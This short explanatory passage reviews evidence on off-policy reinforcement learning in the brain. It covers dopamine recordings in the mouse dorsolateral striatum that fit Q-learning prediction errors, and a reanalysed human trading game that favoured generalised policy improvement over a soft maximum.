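No reported data make this comparison. The closest recordings are in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the striatum has to learn off-policy because other brain regions, such as the motor cortex, also drive behaviour. In freely moving mice with no set task, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum fitted a Q-learning prediction error better than the standard prediction error based on state values. This favours off-policy learning,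 as Mahajan and Seymour's theory does. But Lindsey and colleagues modelled a single value signal, so the action that is best for that channel is also best for the whole animal.

The closest test in people is a trading game by Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, which Mahajan and Seymour reanalysed. Players made two choices in a row to collect three resources, whose prices changed between rounds. After 100 rounds they faced a new combination of prices. Their choices fitted generalised policy improvement best, whereas the soft maximum favoured a different outcome. This is evidence against the soft maximum as an account of how people play this game, though only about 60% of the players learned well enough to be included in the analysis. The experimenters also told players the prices and asked them to maximise the total, which may have encouraged deliberate calculation. An animal whose needs change through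 hunger and thirst gets no such instructions, and may rely more on stored values.
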